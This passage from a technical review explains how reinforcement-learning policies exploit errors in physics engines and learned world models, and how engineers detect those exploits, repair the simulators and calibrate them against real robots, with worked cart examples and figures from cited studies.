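Greater accuracy does not fully remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. A cart simulator with too much friction does this when it ranks 4.85 m/s above 3.43 m/s, although 3.43 m/s is better on the slippery floor. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, as a neural network's can, a simulator avoids this only if it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same return. The theorem does not establish whether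 training would find the inverted pair or whether the difference would matter, so the paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a simulator can be run before inversions larger than a chosen tolerance become possible.

### Dividing a data budget

Many learned simulators predict the reward as well as the next state, and reward data can be expensive when people have to supply the scores. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended the lemma's reasoning to this case. Write ε_rew for the largest error in the predicted reward and ε_dyn for the largest error in the predicted next state, now measured as a distance. The return gap is then at most

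ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn,

where C grows with γ and with how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes of state. The formula requires that errors do not build up too fast along a run.

For a fixed budget, this bound is smallest when the ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples is proportional to ε_dyn/ε_rew multiplied by the price of a reward sample relative to a dynamics sample. In an artificial control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times more data cut the dynamics error by only about 22% but the reward error by about 89%. If errors fall at these rates, collecting 100 times more dynamics data requires only about 14 times more reward data, so dynamics data takes up a growing share of the budget.

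The formula is better at giving the direction than the amount. The bound held on all 525 test systems, but it was typically 65 times larger than the actual gap. When Timor and colleagues used the bound's worst-case constants, the recommended ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high on one group of systems. Their analysis of noisy reward labels is easier to apply. Averaging over many rollouts reduces random errors in the labels but not systematic ones.

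### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

The basic routine, which dates from Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991), is to collect real experience, improve the model with it, and train the policy on the model's output. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned simulator and saw it exploit the simulator's errors, so they made the simulator noisier. MBPO, which Janner and colleagues published in 2019, instead starts each rollout from a state that the real system has visited and runs it for only a few steps, so errors have little time to grow.

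Shorter rollouts rely less on the simulator and more on a value estimate, a learned prediction of the reward still to come after the last imagined step. These estimates tend to be too high for unfamiliar actions. After H steps, the value estimate enters the total return with weight γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512.

Engineers also need to know where the simulator is unreliable. The common method is an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same data. They agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere. MOPO, a method from 2020, turns the disagreement u(s, a) into a penalty and trains on

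r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Safety methods do the same with cost, adding the disagreement to it.) MOReL, from the same year, ends a rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold.

Suppose the cart's recordings contain only stops from about 3.4 m/s on the slippery floor. Three networks predict slides of 1.95, 1.97 and 1.99 m at that speed, but 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9 m at 4.85 m/s, where they have no data. A policy trained on the first network alone would choose the higher speed, since 1.9 m is within the limit. If the score is instead the speed minus λu, where u is the standard deviation of the three predictions and λ = 2, the higher speed's score drops from 4.85 to 3.22. The lower speed's score stays at about 3.37, so training picks the lower, safe speed. With λ = 1, the higher speed would still score better, 4.03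 to 3.38.

λ is harder to choose because the ratio of error to disagreement can change over a rollout. Singh measured this for the ensemble version of the Robotic World Model, which has five output layers on one shared network. At 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the true outcome lay within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single λ is right for a whole rollout. Disagreement is too low partly because the five output layers share 89% of their parameters and can hardly disagree about errors that come from the shared part.

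A large penalty can also keep a policy from discovering better actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions when the recordings cover only one. A strongly penalized policy always chooses the familiar action, even if the other is better. A policy trained without a penalty across many plausible models tries the unfamiliar action briefly and keeps whichever works. The paper's algorithm drops the penalty, runs rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and cuts them off where the ensemble's predictions differ too much. On 33 standard datasets it did about as well as the leading penalized methods, and it set the best result so far on seven. On a machine that can do damage, however, trying the unfamiliar action even once may cause an accident.

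A controller can also limit how far ahead it plans while it operates. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) plans only three steps ahead with a learned model and penalizes disagreement between several value estimates. The controller carries out the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again, so prediction errors accumulate over at most three steps.

### More accurate simulators, worse walking

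Singh then trained walking policies inside learned simulators and tested them in a physics model of the robot that he had built by hand in MuJoCo. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model. In a first trial, a policy from the developers' released simulator fell in 10% of episodes. Policies from three simulators that Singh had trained on the released recordings fell in every episode, although their imagined returns were higher, at 3.8 to 5.1 compared with 2.1 for the policy from the released simulator.

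In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. Much of this gap is due to the recordings. They contain 200 s of steady trotting and no falls, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. The failed policies also moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' policy does.

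Training on more data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps of motion in the physics model and trained new simulators on them. The best one predicted the physics more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the developers' policy, which walks well in the physics model, fell in 39% of imagined episodes in this new simulator but in none in the released one. In a less-trained version, the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so new policies learned to end the episode at once, and imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributed part of the problem to his own choices about scaling and training time.

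He then trained the released simulator a little further on data from the physics model and tested 18 copies from different stages. For each copy he trained two or three policies and scored their walking on a scale where the developers' policy gets 0.94 and standing still gets 0.07. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15. All 18 copies predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but only two were more accurate 100 steps ahead. Thirteen copies failed. At the original learning rate, 20 further training steps were enough to cause failure.

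Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a much better guide. How well it walked there had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well new policies later walked in the physics model. This test needs a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original.

The audit was done entirely in simulation, including the recordings. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and a 2017 laptop limited each policy to 500 training updates. Even policies from the released simulator fell in 37% of episodes in a later test. All 18 copies derive from one simulator, and the main statistical tests that Singh had specified in advance were inconclusive. The audit is good evidence that low prediction error does not guarantee a usable simulator, but weak evidence about how often simulators with low prediction error are unusable.

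### Real wins that collapsed unnoticed

One remedy for misleading imagined results is to keep testing in the real environment during training. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, could do this easily because the "real" environment was a computer game. Two teams of five heroes fight over towers, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. Kieto trained a policy for all five heroes of one team entirely inside a learned simulator of the game, using imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with 15 to 20 in similar systems. He then played it against the game's built-in policy.

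At first every long training run collapsed. Real wins rose to about 30 in 60 test games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. No quantity measured inside the simulator tracked the fall, and imagined reward, imagined deaths and the randomness of the policy's actions each correlated with real wins at no more than 0.37 in absolute value. Real kills and real deaths did track it, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulator gave too much reward for safely gathering experience points, and the reward also penalized deaths, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy.

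One of Kieto's two main changes was to keep retraining the simulator on the policy's newest real games, which made up a quarter of every training batch. The original simulator had been well calibrated on its own training games, but on the policy's games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as happened. Retraining lowered the ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto froze the old and new simulators and trained policies in each with the same recipe. Policies trained in the old simulator won 49.0% of 600 real games, and those trained in the new one won 58.2%.

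The other change was an anchor, a penalty on differences between the policy's action probabilities and those of the best policy tested so far. A new policy became the anchor only if it won at least nine more of 300 fresh games than the old one. In a separate test, which Kieto ran only once, an anchor alone stopped the collapse. With retraining, the anchor and no penalty for deaths, the final policy won 421 of 600 games (70.2%) on one side of the map and none on the other. The game favors the first side, which wins every game when the opponent plays itself.

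The policy's weaknesses resembled the simulator's. Heroes died 42% as often in the simulator as in real games, and in real games the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every kill. Kieto infers that a policy inherits its simulator's weaknesses, but he has not tested this by correcting one of them, and the policy already played this way before retraining began. The result also comes from single runs against one opponent, and the final policy was the best of 13 that he scored on the reserved games.

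The main obstacle to using the method on a physical machine is the number of real trials it needs. The project played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between policies, and losing a game harms nobody. The retraining half of the method is already used for robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which improves robot policies inside a video-predicting simulator and adds each updated policy's rollouts to the simulator's training data. A fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

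### Repairing a simulator from preferences

When new real data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, people may still be able to see that an imagined motion is impossible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgements to correct the simulator itself. A labeller compares two short pieces of imagined motion and picks the more realistic one. The simulator assigns each piece σ a log-likelihood ℓ(σ), the logarithm of how probable that motion is under its own dynamics. Training adjusts the network so that

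P(σ⁰ preferred to σ¹) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ¹) − ℓ(σ⁰)))

matches the labeller's choices, which makes realistic motion more probable and impossible motion less so.

Labellers must be asked about realism. If they judge success instead, they may prefer a simulated agent that clips through a wall and reaches its goal in 3 steps instead of 7, and so reinforce the exploit.

Each choice carries little information. Trained from scratch, the method needed around a million labels to become as accurate as ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from an existing simulator and spends its labels where an ensemble disagrees most, recalculating the disagreement after each round. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while labels spread evenly reached 93.2%. In a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the simulator,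 but even 100,000 evenly spread labels made it worse because training on them overwrote things it had already learned.

A program that knew the true dynamics supplied all the labels, so the experiments provide little evidence about labels from people, who make mistakes and may miss a 5% error in friction. The test environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues judged the repairs by prediction error and ensemble disagreement. Singh's 13 failed copies are a good reason to train policies in a repaired simulator before trusting it.

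## Checking a policy for simulator exploits and removing them

A physics engine is easier to check than a learned simulator, because an engineer can change its time step, its solver or a parameter and run the same policy again. If the return collapses after a change that would make no difference in reality, the policy was probably relying on a simulator error. Every check misses some exploits, though, and a policy that makes a cart tunnel through a wall passes several checks.

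### Watching and replaying episodes

Watching recorded episodes takes little effort and reveals exploits as conspicuous as the seekers riding boxes in hide-and-seek, but it misses faults that last a single physics step. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts objects into containers. In one episode, the arm placed a can in a basket and let go, and within one 4 ms step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. The video shows the can flying out but not what launched it. In such episodes, the physics engine, PhysX, typically computed an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and a thin basket wall that the can was not touching, then removed the whole overlap in one step.

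The benchmark counted that episode as the policy's failure, but the same fault also produced undeserved successes. LingBot-VA, one of the models that controlled the arm, succeeded in 19 episodes with such an ejection. Ten of them failed when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same motor commands with the ejection slowed down. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step, repeats an episode exactly and then repeats it with one setting changed. The exact repeat must start from the beginning of the episode, because PhysX cannot restore a saved state precisely once bodies touch. The setting should change just before the suspicious event, because changing it from the first step also alters other outcomes.

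Rerunning the policy with a smaller time step reveals the cart's tunnelling. Suppose the front of the 5 cm wall is 1.02 m away and the cart, again at 10 m/s, earns a return of 10 for getting past it. With a 10 ms step, the engine checks for collisions at 1.00 m and 1.10 m and finds none, so the cart earns 10 every time. With a 5 ms step, the engine also checks at 1.05 m, inside the wall, so the cart crashes in every run and its return drops to 0. During this test, the policy should keep acting at its original rate, with more physics steps between actions, so that its timing doesn't change too. One halving is not enough to clear a policy, because a cart at 20 m/s covers 10 cm in 5 ms and skips the wall again. The engineer should keep halving the step until the return stops changing.

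*The Impact of Time Step Frequency on the Realism of Robotic Manipulation* (2023) explains that modern contact solvers converge quickly when they take many small steps with a single iteration each. But step size does not cause PhysX's false overlap, and a smaller step would throw the can harder. The overlap's median depth was 21.5 mm, so removing it takes a speed of 5.4 m/s in one 4 ms step and would take 10.8 m/s in a 2 ms step. Extra solver iterations also threw the can harder in a test without the robot, where it left at 16.8 m/s instead of 8.8 m/s.

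### Laws of physics and data sheets

Some rules hold in any world, and a program can test them at every step. One is that a robot and the objects around it cannot gain more energy than the motors supply:

E(t + Δt) − E(t) ≤ Σᵢ τᵢ ωᵢ Δt.

Here E is the total kinetic and potential energy, and τᵢ and ωᵢ are the torque and speed of joint i. A small tolerance allows for rounding. This test catches bodies that a contact spring throws into the air and swimmers that gain speed from integration errors. The flying can gained 2.4 J that the motors had not supplied.

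SimuGuard uses a cruder version, which flags an object that starts moving on contact and exceeds 1.5 times the speed that falling could have given it. Engineers who reviewed the clips agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can task. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real faults, so a flag should prompt someone to review the episode but should not change the score by itself.

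The engineer should also compare penetration depth with the gap that the task depends on. An overlap of half a millimetre is harmless under a walking robot's foot but determines whether a peg fits a hole. For motors, the engineer should compare the simulated output with the data sheet. A 20 kg cart that reaches 4.85 m/s within one second gains 235 J, so its motor has to deliver at least 235 W on average. If the real motor is rated at 150 W, the simulator lacks a power limit.

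The tunnelling cart passes all of these tests. Its speed never changes, so its energy balances, and the overlap is zero whenever the engine checks for it. A floor with too much friction also passes, because it violates no physical law.

### Jitter and small changes

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), and the resulting jittery motion often fails on real robots. When it doesn't fail, it wears out components. An engineer can measure jitter as the average change between successive actions, or as the share of the command signal that is too fast for the motor to follow. Filtering out the fast part and running the policy again shows whether the return depends on it. This check finds policies that balance by reversing the torque at every step, but it misses slow, smooth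 exploits, including the tunnelling cart.

Small changes in speed, mass or friction do expose that cart's exploit. At 9.5 m/s instead of 10, it covers 9.5 cm per step and is at 1.045 m after eleven steps, inside the wall. Exploits often depend on exact timing, so a return that collapses after a 5% change may indicate one. It can also mean that a policy with no exploit has no safety margin. The braking cart that arrives at 4.85 m/s exploits nothing, but with 5% less friction it slides 2.11 m and overruns. Like SPOTA, varying the friction does not reveal a missing brake delay.

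### Running the policy in a second engine

Physics engines differ most in how they treat contact. MuJoCo, for example, removes an overlap between objects gradually over several steps. When Zhou and colleagues placed a can in a basket at 300 positions, it flew out at 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. A policy that depends on one engine's contact rules is therefore likely to fail in another.

The differences can be very large. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a humanoid robot to imitate 14 recorded human motions in three engines. They counted an attempt as a success if the body never strayed more than 0.5 m, on average, from the recording. These are the success rates of each policy in its own engine and in the others:

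| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Training in all three engines at once raised success to 56% in MuJoCo, which none of the policies had seen. That is far above two of the single-engine results but only 6 percentage points above training in Isaac Gym alone. Lei and colleagues also trained policies in several engines and then ran them on a real humanoid. They report that all of these policies worked but give no success rates, and they had also randomized physical parameters.

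*UniLab* (2026) moved humanoid policies between the engines MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni, and the average error in joint position stayed within 2 cm of its original value, even for a wall flip. When two engines are this similar, passing a test in the second is only weak evidence that a policy doesn't exploit flaws in the first.

A policy that fails in a very different engine may not be exploiting the original simulator. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tested seven models that control robots from camera images and had been trained on images rendered in MuJoCo. All seven failed completely in Isaac Sim, even under standard conditions, partly because Isaac Sim renders images differently. An engineer can also spoil the test by adjusting the second engine until the policy passes. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a four-legged robot's feet slid in MuJoCo. Raising the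 friction almost stopped the sliding but gave the feet an unrealistic grip.

*Booster Lab* (2026) describes a typical routine for humanoid robots. Engineers run the trained policy in MuJoCo, then in another simulator, Webots, with the same robot model and software interface as on the real machine, and only then on hardware. If the policy fails at any stage, they change the training data, the simulator settings or the range of randomization.

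### How well simulated failures predict real ones

Measuring how often a second engine predicts real failures requires testing the same policies in both engines and many times on the real machine. Researchers often use the second engine to avoid those real trials. *SimEX* (2026), for instance, uses an independently built simulator in place of the robot because repeating every run on hardware would be impractical.

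The closest figures for driving come from Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, who searched for roads on which lane-keeping software leaves its lane. When they searched with one simulator, only 47% of the failures recurred in all three simulators they used. When two simulators judged every road during the search, 70% did. They assume that a failure in all three is a real defect, but they did not test this with a car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted failures better than either alone, but those failures occurred in a digital twin, which is itself a simulator.

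Most comparisons with real robots involve only one simulator. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran matched episodes in simulation and on a real arm, and the outcomes agreed in 56 to 91% of them, depending on the policy. When they disagreed, the policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 cases and only in reality in 10. Every policy's success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Success in simulation was therefore weak evidence of safety, though failure there was a fairly reliable warning.

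Simulator errors may distort comparisons between policies less than they distort absolute scores, but the rankings can still be wrong. PhysX as released ranked another model, HyVLA, first among five, whereas the engine that Zhou and colleagues repaired ranked all five in the same order as tests on a real robot did.

### Remedies

Repairing the engine comes first, because the other remedies leave the error in place. Shortening the time step to 5 ms only raises the speed at which the cart can tunnel from 5 to 10 m/s. Continuous collision detection, which checks the whole path between two steps, stops tunnelling at any speed. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying cans to a numerical threshold that made PhysX mishandle small triangles. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the container tasks, up from 89, and no objects flew out. On 39 other tasks its score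 hardly changed (719 of 780 against 721), which suggests that the repair had no side effects.

They also tried capping the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies. The cap slowed the cans, but leaving it on for whole episodes changed the task, and success on one of the container tasks fell from 90% to 50%.

The simulator should include the missing limits on torque, speed and power, along with any known delay. Some engineers also keep the policy well inside those limits. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) penalized joint speeds and torques above one sixth of their robot arm's maximum. They added the penalty only after the policy had learned the task.

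Action smoothing removes jitter, but each method has a drawback. Filtering the commands is simple but slows the robot's reaction to a push. Penalizing the change between successive actions, the usual choice for walking robots, requires tuning by hand. Penalizing the action Jacobian, which measures how strongly the action responds to small changes in the policy's observations, requires less tuning but much more computation. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalizes differences between successive changes, aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁, which allows steady movement but discourages rapid reversals.

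The effect of a smoothing term is hard to predict. In *PhySA* (2026), one training run with such a term reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three repetitions reduced it by only 7.2% on average, which could be chance, and the reduction in another engine was 2.2%. The jitter check therefore has to be run after the smoothing term is added.

After any repair, the policy needs retraining and another round of checks, partly because it may exploit another error. *Physical AI* describes this process for a robot that had failed to open a drawer. Engineers retrained the policy, screened it in simulation and then tried it on other drawers, at the same site and elsewhere, to confirm that the repair worked on more than the original cabinet.

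### IndustReal: withholding the reward

When an engine fault is too expensive to remove, training can stop rewarding its use. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, did this for a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Their engine lets peg and socket overlap slightly, and a policy can learn to push the peg through the material. The remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, processes each training episode as follows:

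1. Pick 1,000 points on and inside the model of the peg.
2. For each point that lies inside the material of the socket, compute the distance to the socket's nearest surface. The largest of these distances, d, is the penetration depth.
3. If d exceeds 1 mm, leave the episode's return out of the policy update.
4. Otherwise multiply the return by 1 − tanh(d/s), where s is a fixed length scale.

Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, the weight falls as the overlap grows. With s = 1 mm, for example, the weight is 0.90 for an overlap of 0.1 mm, 0.54 for 0.5 mm and 0.28 for 0.9 mm. The filter alone would let through overlaps larger than the clearance. Anyone who copies the weight should check the sign of the returns, because multiplying a return of −10 by 0.5 raises it to −5, which rewards the exploit.

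Tang and colleagues compared four variants: no correction, the filter alone, the weight alone, and both. They tested each with five random seeds and 1,000 simulated trials per seed. They counted successes in several ways, from accepting every insertion to accepting only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. The filter and weight together had a success rate of 84.9 to 87.6%. The other three variants never got above 40%, even when every insertion counted.

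The uncorrected policy therefore did poorly even at exploiting the simulator, which suggests that exploitable contacts can also keep a policy from learning the task. It is less clear why the weight alone did so badly, since with a 1 mm scale it would leave only 4% of the return at an overlap of 2 mm.

Without further training, the policies completed 100 of 120 insertions on a real arm. When the arm also had to find the parts, pick them up and carry them, it completed 107 of 120. Tang and colleagues tested the four variants only in simulation, so the real trials show that the whole system works but don't isolate the effect of the update.

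Removing the artificial friction and damping that engineers often add to keep a simulation stable also helped. So did adding each action to the arm's previous target instead of its current position, which lets small errors build up into a stronger command so that friction does not leave the arm short of its goal. Most of the remaining failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole, which a measure of overlap cannot detect.

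### Later assembly work

Results since then have varied widely. *AutoMate* (2024) trained separate policies for many parts, and their success on the real robot was on average 4.15% lower than in simulation. *SRSA* (2025) tested AutoMate's method and its own on five parts after deliberately short training. AutoMate's method succeeded in 27 of 50 real trials, and SRSA's succeeded in 45. *CoRMA* (2026) tested policies trained with *FORGE* (2024), a method that limits contact force to make transfer safer. These policies were nearly perfect in simulation but succeeded in 25% of real gear assemblies and 12.5% of real peg insertions.

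Bronars and colleagues (October 2026) worked on the physics engine instead of the reward. MuJoCo treats every object as if its hollows were filled in, so a hole has to be built from several solid pieces around an empty space. Automatic methods for dividing an object into such pieces left some material inside the hole, and in a test a perfectly centred peg jammed or stopped on the rim. Bronars and colleagues wrote a generator that builds the pieces exactly, with any error making the hole slightly larger. They ran the physics at 1,000 steps per second, compared with 120 in IndustReal.

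Their policy senses only the arm's joints, without a camera or force sensor, and finds the hole by feel. On the real arm, it inserted the peg in 173 of 237 trials (73%), across eight kinds of peg with 0.5 to 1.5 mm of clearance on each side. IndustReal's success rate for pegs was 77%, but its policy received the approximate position of the hole. The blind policy succeeded in 73 to 80% of trials on pegs like those in training and 66 to 72% on other pegs.

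### Errors that every check misses

All these checks compare the simulator with a reference that a person chose, such as a law of physics or another engine. They can overlook the braking cart's missing 0.2 s delay, because the omission breaks no law and does not depend on the time step, and a second engine without the delay gives the same wrong stopping distance. Bronars and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in their comparison. With soft contact settings, pegs up to 0.02 mm too wide slipped into the hole under every method of modelling the hole's shape, including the exact one, because all the methods used the same contact solver.

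Errors in the scene description also remain when the engine changes. Many of the real-world failures in *SO-101 Bench* happened because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place. A second engine that loaded the same description would have given the bin the same wrong weight. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) guards against this by checking its second simulator, a MuJoCo model of the robot, against the hardware before using it to evaluate policies.

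## Calibrating the simulator against the real machine

A kitchen scale would have exposed the overweight plastic bin in *SO-101 Bench*. Friction, motor lag and losses in gears are harder to measure, because they show only in how the machine moves. Engineers estimate them by adjusting the simulator until it reproduces recorded motion. This is system identification, and the offline kind, which happens before training, has four steps:

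1. Choose motions in which every unknown parameter matters. A cart that rolls at a steady speed gives no information about its brakes.
2. Run those motions on the real machine and record the states s and the commands a.
3. Find the parameter values φ with which the simulator best reproduces the recording.
4. Use the fitted simulator to predict a recorded motion that took no part in the fit.

Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write step 3 as choosing the φ that minimizes

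Σₜ ‖ f(sₜ, aₜ; φ) − sₜ₊₁ ‖²,

where f is the simulator's prediction one step ahead. They treat the physics engine as a black box and search with CMA-ES, a method that simulates a batch of random guesses, centres the next batch on the guesses that fitted best, and repeats. This has become practical because a graphics card can simulate thousands of guesses at once.

### Why a good fit can be wrong

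The braking cart is on the slippery floor (μ = 0.3), and its brakes need 0.2 s to engage. The engineer has added a delay τ to the simulator but knows neither its length nor the friction. The stopping distance is vτ + v²/(2μg), so two stops from different speeds should determine both unknowns. From 3.30 and 3.43 m/s, the cart stops after 2.51 and 2.69 m. If the engineer reads the longer distance as 2 cm too long, the values that fit both readings exactly are μ = 0.24 and τ = 0.05 s, both far from the true values.

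Step 4 may not catch this. For a third stop, from 3.35 m/s, the fitted simulator is accurate to within 1 cm because its errors in friction and delay nearly cancel. At 1 m/s it predicts a stopping distance of 0.27 m, but the real cart takes 0.37 m. If the engineer keeps the 0.05 s delay and moves the cart to a floor whose friction coefficient is known to be 0.9, the simulator allows 5.5 m/s, and the real cart needs about 2.8 m to stop from that speed. Fitting to stops from 1 and 3.43 m/s, with the same 2 cm misreading, would have given μ = 0.30 and τ = 0.20 s.

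Shin and colleagues work out how an error moves from one parameter to another in a simple system,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + b uₜ − c vₜ + noise,

where u is the command, v the velocity, b the strength of the response and c the damping. If the engineer's value for the damping is off by Δc, the best-fitting b is off on average by

Δc · Σ uₜvₜ / Σ uₜ².

The sum Σ uₜvₜ is large when the machine pushes hardest while already moving fast in the same direction. Moving more violently does not help, because it enlarges both sums. Alternating between phases in which acceleration dominates and phases in which speed dominates makes the products cancel. A person can plan these phases by hand for two parameters, but not for the dozens in a humanoid model.

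Their method therefore searches for the commands automatically. For each parameter, it estimates the share of the parameter's effect on the motion that no combination of the others could reproduce. In the two-parameter system, this share is 1 − (Σ uv)² / (Σ u² Σ v²). For the cart, it is 0.0004 with stops from 3.30 and 3.43 m/s and 0.04 with stops from 1 and 3.43 m/s. The method splits the motion into segments, takes each parameter's highest share in any segment and adds up the logarithms of those shares, so a single indistinguishable parameter sharply lowers the total. It changes only the commands given to the robot's existing policy, such as walking speed, which keeps data collection reasonably safe.

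In simulated tests on a linear system, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone, this reduced parameter error by an average of 39.6% compared with the best earlier method. Shin and colleagues also tried it on a real K1 humanoid, where the fitted simulator matched the robot's motion more closely. The true parameter values of real hardware are unknown, so that test could check only the simulator's predictions, which can be accurate even when the parameters are wrong, as the cart example shows.

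In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht goes further and says that nobody can identify the parameters of a machine that runs under feedback, as expensive robots always do. Suppose that x′ = Ax + Bu and the controller sets u = Kx. The recording then shows only x′ = (A + BK)x, and for any matrix E

A + BK = (A − EK) + (B + E)K,

so the pair A − EK and B + E explains the data equally well. Recht's pair x′ = 1.1x + u and z′ = 0.5z + 0.4u, which move identically when u is minus the state, is an instance. The argument depends on the command being a fixed function of the state, though. If the engineer adds a known jolt e to the command, the next state moves by e in one system and by 0.4e in the other. His objection is a good reason not to calibrate from ordinary operation alone, but it does not rule out calibration.

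### Learning what the equations leave out

System identification can set only the parameters that the simulator has. To capture effects that the simulator's equations leave out, engineers train a neural network on recordings from the real machine and insert it into the simulator. In the best-known early case, from 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network to predict the torque at each joint of the four-legged robot ANYmal from the joint's recent position and velocity errors. They trained policies in a simulator that used this network as its motor model. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes using such a network for a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot whose policies had transferred poorly before the network was added. The 2019 method requires torque sensors, which most commercial robots lack.

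*Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Tan, 2021) introduced SimGAN, which keeps the simulator's physics equations but makes their parameters depend on the robot's state, so that a motor can be weaker at high speed, for example. One network sets the parameters and is rewarded when a second network, trained to tell simulated motion from real motion, classifies simulated motion as real. Less than ten minutes of data were enough to improve a four-legged robot's walk on a soft floor, though another simulator stood in for the real floor because the team had little access to robots in 2020.

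A residual model keeps the physics engine and learns only a correction to it. Suppose the cart weighs 20 kg and the simulator uses μ = 0.6 with no brake delay. The simulated brakes apply 118 N as soon as the command is given. On the real slippery floor, the braking force is zero for 0.2 s and then 59 N. The residual model therefore has to push the simulated cart forward with 118 N for the first 0.2 s and with 59 N after that. To learn when to reduce the push, it needs a long enough input history. If its input covers only the last 0.1 s, it receives the same input at 0.12 s and 0.19 s after the command, with the brake command on and the speed steady, and cannot learn when to make the change.

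### The Unsupervised Actuator Net

Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, wanted a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to throw a ball as far as possible. That kind of reward is easy to exploit because it doesn't tie the policy to a reference motion. The arm's joints use harmonic drives, compact gears with uneven friction and lag. The arm has no torque sensors, and motor current is a poor predictor of these gears' output torque.

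Their Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN) is a small network π_UAN that adds a corrective torque to the simulated one. Its objective is

min ‖ f_real(s, τ) − f_sim(s, τ + π_UAN(e)) ‖,

where τ is now the commanded torque and e contains the joint's position and velocity errors over the last 20 steps of 5 ms, or 100 ms. The recordings show where the joint went but not which correction would have taken the simulated joint there, so there are no labels for ordinary supervised training. Fey and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. Each episode starts from a recorded state and replays 20 s of recorded torques with the network's corrections added. The reward is higher the closer the simulated joint stays to the recorded position, with a smaller term for smooth corrections. Long replays also teach the network to stay stable over thousands of steps.

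Two restrictions guard against overfitting. A single network, shared by all the arm joints, processes each joint separately, and its only input is that joint's errors. It can't learn, for example, that the elbow lags whenever the shoulder turns.

They chose not to record a trained policy at work, because they wanted to cover more of the states the arm can reach. They drove one joint at a time with square and sine waves of torque, about 50 s per joint, and then sent random torques to all joints at once for about five minutes. They compared six versions of the simulator by how well each replayed the recordings and by how well a throwing policy trained in it worked on the real arm, which they bolted down for this test:

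| Simulator | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | The arm strayed and never threw the ball |
| Randomized gains, friction and motor inertia | Unstable motion |
| The same, with identification during operation | Unstable, though better than randomization alone |
| Fitted friction, damping and motor inertia | Threw the ball with jittery motion, worse than in simulation |
| Supervised network with torques estimated from current | Threw the ball, worse than in simulation |
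| UAN | Longest real throw and smallest difference from simulation |

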